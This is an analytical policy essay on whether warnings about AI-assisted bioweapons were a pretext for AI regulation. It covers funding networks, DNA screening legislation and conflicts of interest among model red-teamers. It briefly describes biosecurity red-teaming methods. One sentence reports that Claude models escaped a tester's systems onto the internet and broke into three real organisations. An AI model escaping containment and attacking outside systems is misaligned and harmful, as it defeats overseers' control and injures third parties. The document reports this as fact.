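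The companies that had warned about bioweapons disagreed about SB 1047. OpenAI opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. This disagreement suggests that the warnings were not a joint campaign for regulation, since such a campaign would probably have united behind the bill, its most promising result.

### Computation as a stand-in for danger

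Two researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have since developed an argument similar to Newsom's complaint about size. In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) claim that American policymakers came to treat computing power as a measure of how dangerous a model is. Research had shown that language models improve fairly predictably as developers use more computation to build them. Computation was also convenient to regulate, because officials can count chips and license their export, whereas a user's intentions are hard to observe. Officials never settled on a definition of the "weaponization" they wanted to prevent, so limiting computation gradually became the goal, and a worry about particular weapons came to justify controls on large language models in general.

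Gupta and Reddie think these controls miss much of the danger. A compute threshold set for frontier language models would not cover the AI models used by the Ukrainian military, which run on modest hardware and are about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models. It would also miss AI built for drug discovery, which researchers have shown can be repurposed to generate thousands of potentially lethal compounds.

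Their argument is stronger for drones than for biological weapons. A small model can learn to recognise a tank, but coaching an untrained person through months of laboratory work takes broad knowledge and sound reasoning, and more computation has fairly dependably improved both. Biological design tools fit their argument better, because a specialist tool can be dangerous at a fraction of the size of a general-purpose model. But in describing Biden's order, they discuss the 10^26 threshold and leave out the much lower one for models trained on biological data.

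In the history Gupta and Reddie describe, commercial interests also mostly pushed towards weaker controls. In January 2025 the Commerce Department extended its restrictions on advanced chips to cover exports of trained models. Within four months it announced it would rescind the new framework, citing the burden on industry and harm to diplomatic relations. In December 2025 the Trump administration approved sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to selected Chinese customers in exchange for a share of the revenue. Gupta and Reddie argue that officials could bargain the controls away so easily because they had never said exactly what harm the controls were meant to stop. Fear of weapons helped officials justify broad rules but did little to keep those rules in place once companies wanted to sell.

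Gupta and Reddie still want substantial regulation. They propose that a government body independent of the companies test what AI systems can do, and that anyone exporting or deploying advanced capabilities be required to show that these do not materially increase risk. Chip makers and owners of large datasets would also have to give testers access. Under their definition, a system capable of designing novel pathogens counts as weaponized whatever its developer intended. Some frontier models might fail such a test, in which case the same companies would still face regulation, but it would be better justified because it would rest on test results.

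When the Trump administration moved towards overseeing frontier models, it relied mainly on fears of hacking rather than bioweapons. In June 2026 the president signed Executive Order 14409, which encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access to advanced models before release. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) described the order as focused on cybersecurity, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* described it similarly. The threat of hacking may therefore have been the most effective argument for regulating AI in 2026.

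### Did the alarm fade once researchers tested it?

More broadly, ITIF argued in 2024 that experts had warned of the risk early and changed their minds after closer study. It cited two experiments. In the first, RAND asked teams to plan a hypothetical biological attack and found no significant difference between the plans of those with a chatbot and those with only the internet. In the second, OpenAI gave research tasks to 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. ITIF concluded that early proposals such as banning open-source models would have seriously stifled innovation without addressing the core concerns.

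ITIF was right about the models of the time, but it treated the results as settling the question for all language models, whereas RAND had limited its finding to the "current generation". By the summer of 2025, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would rule out that its best models could give novices meaningful help. Both companies were judging their own products, but well-known sceptics were among those who signed *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), a June letter to Congress published by the Foundation for American Innovation. The letter says that AI systems now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures in the virologists' own specialisms. It also calls the evidence about present-day threats "genuinely mixed".

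The laboratory evidence still gives ITIF some support. SecureBio and RAND studied transcripts from a 2025 trial in which language models did not meaningfully help novices in a real laboratory. The models often gave incorrect advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, so the novices' lack of tacit knowledge was not the only obstacle. That makes the result slightly less reassuring, because developers can correct bad advice in a later model much more easily than they can give users hands-on skill. No one appears to have published a comparable trial of models released in 2026.

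ITIF also saw the discussion moving towards biosecurity rules that apply whatever technology an attacker uses. The heads of the AI companies asked for such rules two years later.

### The letter to Congress

The letter of June 4, 2026 called for a law requiring sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen orders, check customers and keep records. It also covered the machines that make genetic material, but proposed no rules on AI models. Two think tanks, the conservative-leaning Foundation for American Innovation and the nonpartisan Institute for Progress, organised the letter.

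Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed, as did Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer. People who often disagree with them also signed, including Sayash Kapoor, co-author of the book *AI Snake Oil*, and Aviya Skowron of EleutherAI, a group that develops open models. So did the chief executives of two DNA manufacturers, Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies. The signatories wrote that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI".

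In January, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, had already introduced a suitable bill, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*. It would give the Commerce Department a year to write binding rules for anyone who sells synthetic genetic material, or equipment for making it, to people in the United States. Sellers would have to screen for dangerous sequences on a government list and verify that their customers are legitimate. Auditors would check their work, partly by placing test orders at random intervals. Penalties could reach $750,000 for a company and $500,000 for an individual. The bill places no duty on AI developers. As introduced, it also doesn't explicitly require sellers to keep records of orders, which the letter asked for.

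Congress has not passed it. A House counterpart, H.R. 10197, was introduced only on August 31, and in July the House passed a weaker bill to develop voluntary standards. On November 5 the White House issued its own policy, which takes full effect in October 2027 and will require anyone with federal life-science funding to buy from certified suppliers. In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers, pointed out that the policy does not cover privately funded laboratories. The group now hopes for a law early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. The Senate bill has supporters in both parties and in the industry it would regulate, so if fear of bioweapons were enough to get almost any AI rule through Congress, this one should have passed.

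### Who pays for screening

Few if any critics have attacked the letter in print, but a critic could easily object that AI companies say their products may help people make weapons, then ask another industry to pay for preventing it. On this view, the companies get credit for being responsible, and Congress spends its time on DNA sellers instead of AI developers. AI could also raise that industry's costs. Gammack, in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, warned that most screening systems compare orders with databases of known threats and may become less reliable as AI helps scientists design unfamiliar sequences.

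Defenders of DNA screening reply that most people who wanted to turn a digital design into a dangerous agent would need to obtain physical material, which a seller can refuse to supply. Screening works the same way whether a customer used Claude, an open-weight model or a library, so it covers models that no developer can monitor. The idea also predates chatbots. In 2009, leading DNA companies formed a consortium to develop voluntary screening, and the Cotton–Klobuchar bill drew on the work of a congressional commission on biotechnology, according to *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step* (Evans, Lim and Jeffery, 2026).

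The DNA companies that signed have their own commercial reasons. Gammack, who runs Ansa, wrote that screening is expensive, delays some orders and occasionally means turning away revenue, while a competitor that skips it may win the business. A law would end that competitor's advantage. This resembles what Salop and Scheffman described, except that the firms that screen already bear the cost and want their rivals to bear it too. Kevin Flyangolts, whose company Aclid sells screening software, also signed and would probably gain customers. Hopkins, who favours enforceable requirements, lists regulatory capture among the risks. If the bill limits competition, it will mostly protect established DNA companies.

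The complaint about shifting costs is partly right. AI companies would pay nothing under this bill, and they should probably help fund better screening if their models make screening harder. But the largest DNA sellers are willing to pay, and AI companies such as Anthropic already spend money on misuse classifiers for their own models, an expense they still bear when they ask for DNA screening as well.

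### A pretext or a coalition?

Someone who warns about bioweapons is using them as a pretext if they would want wider control of AI just as much without the biological danger. In a coalition, people with different aims share a concern and support the same measure, and none of them has to mislead anyone. For example, Amodei may fear a lone attacker, Gammack may want fair competition, and Kapoor may doubt most predictions of AI catastrophe but still think that DNA sellers should know their customers.

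A mixed case probably describes more people than either of these. An advocate may sincerely fear bioweapons, worry even more about losing control of AI, and lead with bioweapons because senators understand them. Her argument is honest but incomplete. If she uses it to support rules that would do little to reduce biological risk, senators may think they are voting on a narrower problem than they are.

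The June letter is some evidence that bioweapon risk is not a pretext for wider regulation, since the AI chiefs backed a measure that gave them no power over rival AI developers. The evidence is fairly weak, though, because they gave up almost nothing by signing. The organisers also needed a text that people with opposing views on AI regulation could accept, and many of them would have rejected a demand for licensing models. The plans that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis published that summer also show that the AI chiefs had not given up on wider rules.

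Internal documents would be more revealing. A memo showing that a company chose to warn about bioweapons because the subject polled well, while its own scientists considered the risk negligible, would come close to proving a pretext. Drafts showing that a lobbyist wrote a licensing scheme first and added the biological rationale after other arguments failed would also be hard to explain innocently. Message testing alone would prove little, because honest campaigners also test which arguments work.

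A company's behaviour can be evidence of its motives even without leaked documents. A company using biology as a pretext for wider regulation might quietly oppose DNA screening, since an effective remedy would weaken its case for controlling models. It might reject a rule limited to dangerous biological capabilities and insist on one covering every large model. It would also have little reason to keep paying for voluntary biological safeguards.

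If Congress passes a screening law, the AI companies' next requests may help show whether they wanted model rules mainly to prevent biological attacks. Anyone who did should then accept somewhat narrower rules or explain which biological dangers screening doesn't address. A company that asked for exactly the same powers but now cited cyberattacks instead of bioweapons would look less sincere, although by 2026 it could point to some real cyberattacks.

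## How are the funders, AI companies and government offices connected?

Critics who think biology is a pretext for wider AI rules usually ask who pays the people giving the advice. Often it is Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, who plan to give away most of their fortune of about $20 billion. Coefficient Giving, which Tuna chairs and which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, recommends almost all their grants. Its ideas come largely from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to find the best ways to help others and takes unlikely catastrophes seriously when enough lives are at stake. The largest share of the couple's giving has gone to global health, including malaria prevention. A smaller part has paid for research on AI and pandemics, think tanks that advise Washington, and some of the people who work on AI bills in Congress.

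The payments are public. Politico reported many of them in October 2023 in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, and the funders' grant pages list later gifts to RAND.

| Date | Payment from Open Philanthropy | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $30 million to OpenAI | AI safety work, with no shares in return |
| By 2019 | $55 million to CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University | Launching the think tank |
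| 2021 | $42 million to CSET | Further support |
| 2022 | Nearly $3 million for the Horizon fellowship | Paying the first group of fellows |
| April 2023 | $5.5 million to RAND | AI and other emerging technology |
| May 2023 | $10 million to RAND | Biosecurity |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million to RAND | Emerging technology |
| 2024 | $2.5 million to RAND | Policy training and research |
| After July 2024 | $6 million to RAND | Its Technology and Security Policy Center |

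The five gifts to RAND total $34.5 million. None of these records shows a donor telling a researcher what to conclude. Critics infer influence from the pattern of payments and the careers of the people who received them.

### RAND, CSET and the executive order

Jason Matheny's career connects more of these institutions than anyone else's. He was the founding director of CSET, which got almost all its money from Open Philanthropy. From March 2021 to June 2022 he held senior technology and security posts in the Biden White House. He later became chief executive of RAND, where he controlled how all five gifts were spent. In September 2023 he became one of five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps oversee the company.

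A RAND spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, told Politico that RAND had reviewed Matheny's seat on the trust for conflicts of interest and that he was a "financially disinterested trustee". Hiday said RAND's guidelines "prevent any funder from influencing our analysis or outcomes". CSET also said it had complete discretion over its projects and recommendations. Matheny gave up the seat that December. Anthropic said he did so to avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work.

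Rules like RAND's can stop a donor from rewriting a report, but they do little about a donor who picks a recipient for views the donor already likes. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*, a grant page from the couple's foundation, says Open Philanthropy had "been impressed with Matheny's past work on technology and security". Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records that he could also spend the October gift as he chose. Open Philanthropy had no need to give him instructions, so we can infer little about its influence from the fact that it gave none.

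RAND's effect on policy is clearest in Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests. In October 2023, Matheny told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" due the following week, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. In December, Politico reported that Jeff Alstott and other RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for the section with the reporting rules. In a 2024 letter to Matheny, Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote that the order included all six recommendations Alstott had made to the Senate in September 2023.

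RAND said it made initial recommendations for some of the order's provisions. A spokesperson later told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, which could be true if his staff did the drafting. Only the extent of RAND's involvement is in dispute.

Cruz claimed more than his evidence supported. He called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning firms such as Anthropic and OpenAI, but its money came mainly from a fortune made from Facebook. He also listed Matheny as a current Anthropic trustee nine months after Matheny had left. And he inferred that the order was meant to protect established AI companies, although its main reporting requirement applied to those companies and not to smaller ones.

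Some of RAND's own employees also raised concerns about its AI work, at a meeting. Brendan Bordelon, the Politico reporter who investigated the network, obtained a recording. He told Schreckinger (2023), in *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, that it was not unusual for officials to move from the White House to a think tank that still advised it. He said these officials drew concern because of their link to an ideological movement associated with the top AI companies. Complaints from inside RAND deserve more weight than a letter from a political opponent. Still, the employees worried that RAND had become a means of promoting the movement's ideas, and Bordelon did not point to any finding that someone had altered to please a donor.

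The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used freedom-of-information records to show that Matheny, while at the White House, had recruited Benjamin Buchanan from Georgetown's CSET to work on AI policy. Matheny used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a 1970 law that lets the government borrow specialists from universities and non-profits. Georgetown continued to pay Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university every month.

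Buchanan became an architect of the limits on selling advanced chips to China, which Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep. He said he had followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". The newspaper cautioned that his and Matheny's ties to CSET did not mean its donors had dictated their opinions, since donors often support people who already agree with them. The records also concern chips much more than biology, so they are limited evidence about bioweapon warnings.

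### Fellows in Congress

The Horizon Institute for Public Service places technology specialists in government offices and think tanks and pays their salaries. Politico reported that Open Philanthropy had "effectively created" it in 2022. By October 2023, Horizon fellows working on AI or biosecurity worked in the offices of Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators helping the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, with AI legislation. Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing to license AI developers, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Other current and former fellows worked at the Pentagon, the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security.

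Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called this a conflict of interest. He argued that fellows should not draft laws on subjects where their funder has policy interests or its backers could gain. Open Philanthropy had said on a web page that fellows would be involved in "drafting legislation", but the claim that any of them wrote a law to suit a donor is an inference. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was helping with the licensing plan, and said that the senator made his own decisions.

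Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme pursued no particular policy goals, didn't screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks and didn't direct them to particular congressional offices. Open Philanthropy said it had played no active role in screening, training or placing fellows. But in a document last updated in August 2022, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", though it also said that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. This makes Zwetsloot's reply a little less convincing. It is well short of a test of belief, but people who shared those interests were probably more likely to apply.

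Horizon has grown since then. The Washington Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and reported that Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, has also taken fellows. Some fellows have published essays criticising apocalyptic claims about AI and opposing heavy regulation. At the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, one fellow researched how well those controls could "mitigate converged AI and bio risks". The donor's interests therefore reached an agency's work, though this doesn't show who chose the subject. Horizon says host offices decide what fellows do.

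The fellow in Young's office may be the most direct link between Moskovitz's money and a biosecurity bill. A spokesperson said the fellow did little on AI and mostly supported Young's work on the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology. That commission was behind the Cotton–Klobuchar bill. Nobody has shown what the fellow contributed, and the bill is about DNA sellers, so it is poor evidence of a scheme to regulate AI developers.

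Both supporters and critics told Politico that the network had grown because Washington had so few staff who understood the technology. Zwetsloot said government offices needed permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists couldn't overpower them, and hoped fellowships like his would one day be unnecessary. The shortage persisted in 2026. State legislators alone introduced 1,346 bills on AI that year, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. Transformer argued that Congress should build its own expertise and rely less on fellows and industry briefings.

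Other donors run similar programmes. Akin Gump's *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* (2023) lists six Senate placements through the American Association for the Advancement of Science, including two in the offices of Heinrich and Rounds, which also had Horizon fellows. Bordelon (2023) reported in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* that the association used money from technology companies to help pay its AI fellows. Winters (2022) wrote in *Playing Both Sides* that the philanthropic initiative of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive and a heavy investor in AI, had earlier indirectly paid staff in the White House science office.

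The comparison shows that Horizon is not uniquely sinister, but the conflict of interest Stretton described is no smaller because Google and Microsoft have one too. An office with fellows from two programmes at least hears from people paid by different funders. It would be better off with experts paid by Congress.

### Shares, boards and a marriage

Politico found personal ties between Open Philanthropy and both leading AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2016, Sam Altman of OpenAI led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company, and Asana and OpenAI later shared a director. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first big funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grant-making on AI governance, sat on Anthropic's four-member board. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, is married to Anthropic's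 president, Daniela Amodei, and once shared a home with her brother Dario. Karnofsky was on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, according to Fortune (2025), and has since joined Anthropic.

Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, told Politico it was "misguided" to think that the group, its funders or its grantees had "pecuniary interests" in mind. He said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. By February 2026, when Anthropic (2026) appointed a new director, Muehlhauser was no longer on the board. Moskovitz had already promised to put any profit from his Anthropic shares back into philanthropy. In early 2025 he and Tuna moved the stake, worth an estimated $500 million, into a non-profit vehicle. Tuna told Forbes she wanted to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". The couple own no part of OpenAI.

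The transfer is a good answer to the charge that Moskovitz backs AI rules to make himself richer, but it doesn't remove every financial interest. If Anthropic's value doubled, the stake would be worth about $500 million more, and the couple could use the proceeds to support more causes. A grant-maker who wants that money for unselfish reasons can still be slower to notice that a rule favours Anthropic.

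That interest may be growing. When it changed its name, Coefficient Giving (2025) said it had directed more than $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024, and more than twice that so far in 2025. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, described it as a favourite of Anthropic executives and likely to receive much of the money that Anthropic's staff may give away once the company sells shares to the public. If many of the new donors hold Anthropic stock, Coefficient could become more dependent on that one company, even with more donors.

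Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, rejected the suggestion. "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," he told Smith, pointing out that the OpenAI Foundation supports many of the same causes and had hired one of his colleagues. The suggestion would be easier to judge if Coefficient published how much of its money each year came from people with shares in AI companies.

### From government to AI companies

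In a March 2026 post on X, quoted by the conservative outlet MRC Free Speech America (2026), David Sacks asked followers to guess where Biden's AI staff had gone to work "as soon as the admin was over", and answered "Anthropic". Several did go there. The Daily Beast named Tarun Chhabra, who had coordinated technology policy at the National Security Council, and Benjamin Merkel, Biden's former liaison to the Senate. Buchanan became an adviser to the company.

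Elizabeth Kelly's move from government to Anthropic matters most to the argument about AI safety rules. An official told TIME that she worked on Executive Order 14110 from the beginning. She then became the first director of the US AI Safety Institute. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the institute, under her, reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release. She left in February 2025, soon after Donald Trump took office, and joined Anthropic the next month. She now runs its work on beneficial uses of AI.

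The job moves are documented, but it is an inference that officials went easy on Anthropic, or shaped rules to suit it, because they hoped to work there. No one has produced evidence of that in Kelly's case, and her agreements also covered Anthropic's main competitor. Still, an official can't easily prove that she never thought about a future employer. A waiting period before testers could join the companies they had tested would address this concern without anyone having to establish their motives.

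A more recent case is Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who co-led a working group that advised the state on frontier AI. He became a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in January 2026, and Anthropic later announced that he had stepped down to join the company. The San Francisco Daily Journal's *Former Justice Cuéllar joins Anthropic as global affairs chief* (2026) dates the move to August. Anthropic has also recruited from the Republican side, appointing Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, to its board in February 2026.

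Sacks was wrong to single out Anthropic. The Revolving Door Project's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) counted 22 former senior Biden officials at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic and nine at Meta. The group campaigns against such moves, so it had no reason to favor any of the three companies. Its figures include people who never worked on AI policy. Pirate Wires looked at 35 former Biden staff who had worked on AI policy and found that most of the leading ones had gone to universities and think tanks, while only some had joined the industry.

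These companies have disagreed about AI rules, so their similar hiring probably has more to do with connections, government contracts and experience than with bioweapon warnings. Trump's White House has also drawn on the industry. Common Dreams named Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, as one of the White House's AI advisers.

Some of this movement is deliberate and fairly open. Berger told Smith that philanthropy could train technical experts before governments were ready to regulate, and that regulators might later hire them. A critic could call that planting allies in a future agency, but most governments get their experts on nuclear reactors or aircraft engines the same way. Without such experts, an agency must often ask the companies what their own products do.

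### How a donor can steer a field

Filippa Lentzos, who studies biological threats at King's College London, argued in 2019 that a single large donor can steer which biological risks a field studies by choosing what to fund. Her argument predates ChatGPT by more than three years and does not assume bad faith or secret instructions.

Suppose that 100 researchers work on biological threats. Twenty of them study engineered pandemics that could kill a large part of humanity, and the other 80 study natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and government weapons programmes. A donor who worries about engineered pandemics then pays for 40 new posts on that subject. Specialists in engineered pandemics now make up 60 of 140 researchers, or 43% of the field instead of 20%. A senator who asks researchers in the field what worries them most is now more likely to hear about engineered pandemics, even though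 no one has changed their mind or published anything false.

Bordelon described something similar in AI policy. As he understood it, Open Philanthropy's money often came with few conditions beyond the topic it wanted studied, but there was so much of it that it became hard to turn down. He thought that think tanks ended up repeating one another, and that people who doubted the focus on extreme risks were reluctant to say so on the record. He also said that even critics believed most of the people involved were sincere. His claim that doubters kept quiet is one reporter's impression, however well informed. An anonymous survey of think tank staff would test it better.

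A defender of the donor would question whether the original 20% was the right share. That figure reflected the priorities of governments and other funders, which may have neglected rare disasters. Coefficient deliberately looks for problems that other donors ignore, and considers how important each one is and how much difference money could make. By that standard, a field's change of direction after a grant may correct an old mistake.

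That disagreement is hard to settle for bioterrorism. Coefficient can measure whether a campaign against lead poisoning has reduced the lead in children's blood. It says formal calculations are less useful for judging whether a grant has reduced the chance of a catastrophic biological attack, so it relies more on strategic judgment and on comparing possible grants. This is probably unavoidable, but it means that Coefficient's decisions depend more on its original beliefs about the danger, and the results of its grants do less to correct those beliefs.

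Lentzos's argument holds even if engineered pandemics are the gravest biological danger. A newcomer who believed they were because many people said so would be right, but for a poor reason. She would do better to look for people whose funding didn't depend on the answer, or to read the experiments herself.

In September 2023, Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Alstott's employer, RAND, had already received $15.5 million from Open Philanthropy that year. Grants like those may well be why Romney heard more about biological catastrophe and less about biased or intrusive AI, and the money helps explain why Alstott was testifying and what he talked about. Whether Romney was right to be frightened depended on how much AI models could help someone trying to make a weapon, and RAND, with the same donor, later published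 the reassuring experiment that ITIF cited.

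## Who earns money from testing AI models for biological danger?

AI developers paid some of the scientists behind the warnings of 2023. The developers hire outside experts to find out how much their models know about biological weapons, and these experts have conflicting financial interests. They may overstate the danger of AI because they gain if governments make testing compulsory, but they also want the developer to hire them again, so they may understate the danger of its model.

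### What the money buys

The basic service is red-teaming, in which experts try to get harmful help out of a model before an attacker does. Anthropic hired Gryphon Scientific, an American biosecurity consultancy, to do this in 2023. Its founder, Rocco Casagrande, is a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector. Casagrande (2023), in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, told the Senate that his staff had written several dozen questions about the knowledge someone would need at each stage of a weapons project. They asked each question at least ten times because a model may answer differently each time. They also tested versions that simulated the models of several months or a year earlier. These did significantly worse, which suggested that the models were improving quickly.

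Gryphon had other services to sell besides red-teaming. It held workshops at which more than 20 experts described the kinds of misuse that worried them most, so that Anthropic could train its models not to help with them. It was also building tests that developers could rerun on each new model.

These early contracts were probably small. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) says biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours testing its models. At an assumed and fairly generous rate of $500 an hour, 150 hours would cost $75,000, plus the cost of writing the questions and analysing the answers. The British government paid another company, Gray Swan, about £129,000 to measure models' safeguards and their ability to carry out cyberattacks.

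After experts write a benchmark, which is a set of questions with agreed answers, a computer can mark a new model's replies at little cost. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. One of the three most common was the Virology Capabilities Test from SecureBio, a non-profit. An organisation whose test several developers use has influence well beyond its income, because the test helps determine which models are considered dangerous.

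Many of the best-known testers work mostly on other risks. The non-profit METR mainly studies how well models can carry out long tasks on their own. Irregular, a company that tests models for Anthropic, came to public attention over hacking. A letter from Rep. Casar's office describes how Claude models got onto the internet from Irregular's systems in 2026 and broke into three real organisations. Biology is one of several products the trade offers, so a tester could survive if chatbots turned out to be no use to bioterrorists, though this would be harder for a specialist such as SecureBio.

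### Gryphon Scientific

Casagrande briefed the White House the same year Gryphon began working for AI developers. The essay *How to solve AI biosecurity* dates the visit to spring 2023. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024), he brought a small black box of test tubes. A chatbot had told him what to put in them, and the ingredients could have started a pandemic if assembled correctly.

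That July, Amodei told senators about Anthropic's study with biosecurity experts. Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023) identified Gryphon as the firm Anthropic had hired for those 150 hours. One of the most influential early warnings therefore relied partly on work by a contractor for the company that gave the warning. On December 6, Casagrande wrote in a statement to a Senate forum on AI that the models' abilities had "surprised and dismayed" him, and that he was glad the leading companies had engaged Gryphon.

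Less than five months later, on April 29, 2024, Deloitte (2024) announced that it had bought substantially all of Gryphon's assets. The announcement described Gryphon as "at the forefront of AI safety". Edwards (2024), in *Deloitte Buys Gryphon Scientific in Biosecurity and Public Health Capability Expansion Push*, reported that the companies did not disclose the price. Gryphon had been Anthropic's first supplier of biological expertise, and Anthropic later bought such expertise from Deloitte, which graded the weapon plans in Anthropic's trial with volunteers.

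On its own, Casagrande's sale of Gryphon to Deloitte is weak evidence for a critic who might say he frightened Washington for profit. Gryphon had advised governments and businesses for two decades, but had worked for AI developers for little more than a year. Deloitte's announcement also covered federal health work in much more detail than chatbots. A stronger judgment about motive would require Gryphon's accounts, which would show how much of its income came from AI companies.

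Casagrande's statement also made points that did not help his business. He admitted that nobody had run a large enough experiment to measure how much the models would help an attacker. He also reported that in RAND's early results, teams with a chatbot had done no better on the scientific parts of their plans. He suggested larger experiments, which Gryphon could have helped to run, but an honest scientist would have asked for them too.

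His forecast was somewhat early. He wrote that if Gryphon had done its study a year later, models that could "truly aid misuse" might already have been available. Anthropic began treating its best model as potentially that dangerous only in May 2025, and OpenAI in July, both as a precaution. You would expect an error in this direction from someone with his financial interest, but he did say "might", and one early forecast is weak evidence.

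### Dan Hendrycks and Gray Swan

The charge against Dan Hendrycks was more specific. He runs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit whose lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047, the vetoed California bill that would have required yearly audits. He testified for the bill before a judiciary committee on July 2, 2024. On July 16, Gray Swan, a company he co-founded, publicly launched its business of selling safety tools to AI developers.

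Three days after the launch, Pirate Wires (2024) accused Hendrycks of a potentially significant conflict of interest. The article claimed that his centre's lobbying arm had written the bill "in all but name", and that he could profit from the market the bill would create. His company might also gain power over the industry if its tools became the standard for safety. Nathan Calvin, the lobbying arm's policy counsel, had said in May that it gave technical advice while Wiener and his staff made the final decisions.

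Hendrycks replied that Gray Swan had no plan to offer the audits in the bill. He said the audits, like the work of the accountancy firm PwC, would check whether a developer had done what it promised, not whether its testing was good enough. Pirate Wires objected that an auditor would still need data, which a Gray Swan tool called Shade could collect. This objection is fair, because compulsory audits could bring business to companies that sell such tools as well as to the auditors.

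On July 25 Gray Swan (2024) announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire financial stake and stay on as an unpaid adviser. The company said it took no position on SB 1047, would never be a compliance auditor and did not depend on the bill. *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI* (Goldman, 2024) reported that Hendrycks became an adviser to the data company Scale AI that November for $12 a year. Elon Musk's xAI was paying him $1, and he said he held no shares through his advisory roles. A friendly account, Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 our side of the story*, says he gave away about $20 million in AI company equity.

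Hendrycks had a financial conflict of interest until he gave up his Gray Swan shares, which he did while the legislature was still considering the bill. Unless he told the committee about Gray Swan privately, members who heard him on July 2 may not have known that he had a stake in a company the bill might help. He remained a prominent voice on AI risks, including bioweapons, after giving up the shares, which suggests that they were not the reason for his views. They could still have affected his advice on the audit clause, since that was in the bill before he gave them up.

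### A market in private regulators

Some people want to make testing a regulated industry. In *Regulatory Markets* (2026), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark propose that governments license private companies to regulate AI developers. Officials would set a goal, such as fewer self-driving car accidents, and license any regulator that could show its methods achieved it. Each developer would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose among them and switch. Officials would keep checking results and could suspend the licence of a regulator that did badly.

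Hadfield and Clark's most detailed example is red-teaming for bioweapons. The government would set a date by which every frontier developer, including those releasing open weights, must have a paid contract with a licensed tester. A group of experts would license testers whose work justified "high confidence" that a model would not significantly help terrorists who lacked state support. They expect that, with this new demand for testing, non-profit testers would either attract much larger donations or become companies and seek investors.

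As a customer in this market, Clark's employer, Anthropic, would have to pay for the testing. It might still benefit, since its competitors would have to pay too and it could choose its own regulator. But Hadfield and Clark published a first version of the proposal in December 2019, before Anthropic existed, so Clark did not invent the idea to serve the company. The bioweapons example must be newer, because it cites Gryphon's work for Anthropic.

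The idea has spread beyond AI companies. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* recommends a market of licensed auditors to enforce biological safeguards on frontier models. The government would set the safety goals.

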